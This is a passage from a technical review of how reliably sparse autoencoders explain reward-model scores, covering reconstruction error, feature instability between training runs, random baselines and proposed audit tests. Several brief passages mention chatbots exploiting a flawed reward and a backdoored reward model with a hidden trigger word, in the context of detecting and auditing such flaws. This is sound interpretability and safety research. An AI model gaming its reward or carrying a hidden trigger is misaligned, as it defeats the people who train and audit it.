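Even at the last layer, the features' contributions add up to the score only if the SAE's reconstruction keeps the information that the value head uses. A high share of variance explained doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose an activation differs from the average activation by a vector with a squared length of 100, and the SAE leaves 10 percent of that unexplained. The error then has a squared length of 10, or a length of 3.16. Let the value head have 4,096 weights and a length of one. If the error points in a random direction, it typically shifts the score by

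3.16 / √4096 = 3.16 / 64 ≈ 0.05

If the autoencoder's reconstruction error points straight along the value head, it shifts the score by 3.16. Between two otherwise tied responses, a shift of that size gives one of them a 96 percent chance of being preferred, compared with 51 percent for a shift of 0.05. The share of variance explained is the same in both cases.

Ordinary SAE training penalizes errors in all directions equally, so it gives no priority to preserving the score. If scores in this example have a standard deviation of 2, the value head's direction accounts for 4 of the total variance of 100. An SAE could miss that direction completely and still explain 96 percent of the variance.

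The problem gets worse when one direction dominates the activations. Let p be the share of the variance along that direction. If the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then, as Delisle and Tan show,

share of the rest unexplained ≈ total share unexplained / (1 − p)

In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounted for 97 percent of the variance (p = 0.97), and the SAEs explained 99.6 percent of the total. The 0.4 percent they missed was about 13 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. A reward gap depends on what differs between two responses, so it probably depends mostly on the variance outside that direction.

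The effect on reward models depends on the base model and the tokens used. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token of each text reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent. The SAEs of Shi and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues use only tokens at the ends of sentences, so they should largely avoid the problem. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the share stays at 99.7 percent.

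One remedy is to penalise errors in the score directly. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, trained an SAE on the vector that the value head reads, with this loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (w·h − w·ĥ)²

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. If w has length one, the loss weights an error along the value head 1 + λ times as heavily as an equally large error perpendicular to it. The researchers also added a term to prevent dead features.

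Beigi and colleagues studied a reconstructed reward model because they assumed that an auditor could access only a chatbot trained with the original reward model and the version from before that training. They trained a network of about 98 million parameters to pick the tuned chatbot's response from a set of five, where the other four came from the untuned version. For five known reward models, this network preferred the same response as the original in 84 to 88 percent of pairs.

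The 84 to 88 percent measures how well the network imitates the original reward model. The paper gives no figure for how well the SAE preserves the network's score, but there is some indirect evidence. The researchers flagged features that contributed unusually heavily to responses known to exploit the reward, subtracted their contributions, and trained the chatbot on the rest of the SAE's sum. In one test, the chatbot's true reward reached 4.21, compared with 3.52 after training on the flawed reward, so the SAE's sum must have kept at least some useful information about the score.

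### Dictionaries that change from run to run

A dictionary could preserve the score but divide it arbitrarily among features. One check is to retrain the SAE from a different random starting point. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, did this 96 times on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as present in another run if one of that run's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own.

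On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. The table shows how this varied with the type of SAE. "Stable" features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and "unstable" ones in at most 5 percent. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has a learned threshold below which it doesn't fire.

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
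| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8 percent. For SAFER, Shi and colleagues used the same type of SAE as in the third row, with the same number of features. If the GPT-2 figures carry over to their Llama models, about a tenth of their features would appear in almost no other run.

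Unstable features also tend to be superficial. Automated descriptions of 39 percent of them mention substrings, compared with 11 percent for stable features. Some of the most vivid findings about reward models concern superficial features, such as ones that fire on URL fragments, so it would be worth checking whether those features reappear.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features matter little individually. Removing them hardly changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire.

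This seems to contradict Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important features were the least reproducible, but that finding concerns the very top of the ranking. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Over the whole dictionary, more important features were slightly more reproducible.

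Delisle and Tan trace the anomaly to the dominant direction. An SAE can reconstruct this direction from several features that each point partly along it, as long as their other components cancel. The combination of features differs from run to run. Ablating one of them breaks the cancellation and damages the model, so the feature looks important even if it doesn't represent a meaningful concept.

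Studies of reward models have relied on ranking features by estimated effect. Riggs and Brinkmann selected 300 features this way and had to discard some that fired on almost all text. Those could have been features of this kind, but they might have had other roles.

Delisle and Tan made the top of the ranking more reproducible by removing the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Reproducibility also depended on the type of SAE. On Llama-3.1-8B, 56 percent of the top features reappeared with TopK SAEs and 99 percent with gated SAEs, the type that Liu and colleagues used to study rewording. Across whole dictionaries, though, only 44 to 68 percent of features reappeared, even after the dominant direction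 had been removed.

*Aligned Training* (2026) suggests checking features without a second run by taking the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions, on the theory that the direction that detects a concept should resemble the one that adds it. The dot product correlates at 0.65 with how closely a feature matches one in another dictionary, but only at 0.32 with how well automated descriptions fit the feature.

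### The same score, divided differently

Gerasimov and colleagues partly defend unstable features. These features change from run to run, but together they span nearly the same subspace each time, so two dictionaries may contain the same information and describe it with different directions.

Using a different dictionary would change the list of important features in a reward model, but not necessarily their combined contribution. Suppose the value head points along one axis of a plane, and an activation has a length of 1 along that axis. Dictionary A has a feature on each axis. The feature on the value head's axis fires at 1.0 with a reward alignment of 1, so it contributes the full point. Dictionary B's features are rotated by 45 degrees, so both fire at 0.71 with an alignment of 0.71, and each contributes half a point.

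Both dictionaries explain the score exactly, but ablating the top feature lowers it by 1 point with dictionary A and by half a point with dictionary B. A researcher might therefore conclude that the model has one preference when using dictionary A and two when using dictionary B. Splitting a concept across several features could also explain why ablating one of them often closes only part of the gap. Grouping overlapping features and reporting their total contribution would be more reliable than ranking them individually.

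Checking reproducibility can also reveal dictionaries that only look meaningful. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still score highly on automated interpretation, but few were stable. For a reward model's dictionary, a second training run would therefore be more informative than another set of readable descriptions.

### Random baselines and a model with known features

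*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs with parts fixed at random values also come close to trained ones on other common tests. Classifiers using the best five features did only 3 to 8 percent worse when the features came from a partly random SAE. In another partly random SAE, the decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. Replacing a language model's activations with this SAE's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions about as little as using a fully trained SAE's reconstructions, and sometimes less.

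These results show that such tests can't distinguish trained features from nearly random ones, not that the trained features are wrong. A reward model's score might also stay about the same when its activations are reconstructed with a partly random dictionary, so a study that tests a trained dictionary should include a random one for comparison.

A more direct test requires a model whose true features are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a small language model of this kind on children's stories in *Sparse Transformer* (2026). Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 may fire at a time. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, which is the form an SAE assumes. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Descriptions of them predicted where they would fire with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model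 with the same loss.

The researchers gave an SAE the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones, then found the SAE direction closest to each true direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.465, although the reconstruction error was only 3.8 percent. In 256 dimensions, the best match among 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24, so the SAE's directions were closer to the true ones than chance would predict, but still far from matching them.

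For a reward model, an error of this size could reverse the apparent effect of a feature. Suppose a true direction has a reward alignment of +0.20 and the SAE's closest direction has a cosine similarity of 0.465 with it. The rest of the SAE's direction has a length of 0.885. If that part points along a direction with an alignment of −0.15, the SAE feature's alignment is

0.465 × 0.20 − 0.885 × 0.15 ≈ −0.04

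A researcher would then read the feature as lowering the score, when the concept it stands for raises it.

Korznikov and colleagues got much better results from a transcoder, which has the same structure as an SAE but predicts a component's output from its input. Its directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.709, and its error was 1.0 percent. The transcoder still did better when they changed the number of active features or the sparsity method, with three runs of each. They suggest that an SAE can reconstruct an output using convenient but false features, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce the computation itself.

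It isn't clear how far this result generalizes. The model has only five layers, and its features are simple, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. The comparison also covers only the output of one MLP, while most SAEs for reward models decompose the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many components.

A transcoder could still be useful for part of a reward model. In Skywork, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 198 of every 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. No later layers change its output before the normalisation step and the value head, so a transcoder could divide this contribution into features.

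### Four tests for a reward model's dictionary

One could test whether a dictionary explains a reward model's scores by checking whether reconstruction preserves the scores, whether a few features explain most of the reward gap, whether another training run produces the same features, and whether the SAE improves on a linear probe.

**Reconstruction.** Replace the activations for both responses in a pair with the SAE's reconstructions and compare the new reward gap, Δ̂, with the original one, Δ. Over many pairs,

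share of the gap kept = 1 − mean of (Δ − Δ̂)² / mean of Δ²

A dictionary that made all responses look alike would score 0, so this measure isn't inflated the way "loss recovered" is for language models. But a high average can hide errors in close comparisons. If gaps have a typical size of 3 and errors a typical size of 1, the dictionary scores 89 percent. For pairs with a gap of only 0.5, normally distributed errors of that size would reverse 31 percent of the rankings.

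*SteerRM* comes closest to this test. Sun and colleagues used a similar one to choose between residual-stream and MLP SAEs, each with 131,072 features. They reported changes in individual scores but not in the gaps between scores, and Liu and colleagues reported neither.

To measure how concentrated the score gap is in a few features, one can choose the features with the largest contributions on one set of pairs, then use the formula above to calculate how much of the gap their sum explains on other pairs. Choosing features separately for each pair would be misleading because contributions partly cancel. For example, if four features contribute +3, −2, +1 and −1, the gap is 1, and the top feature alone appears to explain 300 percent of it.

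This is close to the analysis that Nadaf proposed but had not run. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of active features in SARM, but they measured benchmark accuracy rather than the share of the gap.

A dictionary could pass both of these tests without explaining the score. If one feature pointed along the value head and fired in proportion to the score, it would account for nearly the whole gap, but its description would just be "good response". Penalizing score errors, as Beigi and colleagues did, might encourage such a feature. Researchers therefore also need to edit the text and check whether the score changes as expected from the features' descriptions.

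To test reproducibility, researchers can train the SAE several times and compare both the features and their reward alignments. Matching the feature directions isn't enough, because two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 can have quite different alignments. In 2023, Marks and colleagues kept only features on which two dictionaries agreed, but those dictionaries differed in size and were trained on chatbot-style policies instead of reward models. At Nadaf's estimate of 8 to 24 hours per layer, three runs for one layer would take one to three days on a single processor.

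*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists instability between runs among the main failures of SAEs. It also lists identifiability, or whether the data and the training objective determine a single correct dictionary.

At the last layer, the value head is a perfect linear predictor of the score, so no sparse autoencoder can predict it better. It is more useful to compare how well sparse autoencoder features and simpler methods find and remove a specific preference, such as one for length. Results so far mostly favour the simpler methods, such as the length classifiers in *One Bias After Another*, the whole-vector version of SparseRM and the word-frequency classifier of Nagilla and colleagues. The features that Liu and colleagues used to detect rewording are an exception, but their advantage may come from how the researchers averaged the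 tokens.

Training a probe requires examples of a preference someone has already thought of, while an SAE might reveal one nobody suspected. Testing this requires a reward model with a hidden flaw. Liu and colleagues had such a model, Poisoned-Reward-7B, but they chose which features to suppress by comparing texts with and without the trigger word, so they had to know the word in advance. A blind test would give researchers the model and its dictionary but not the trigger word, and check whether they could find it.
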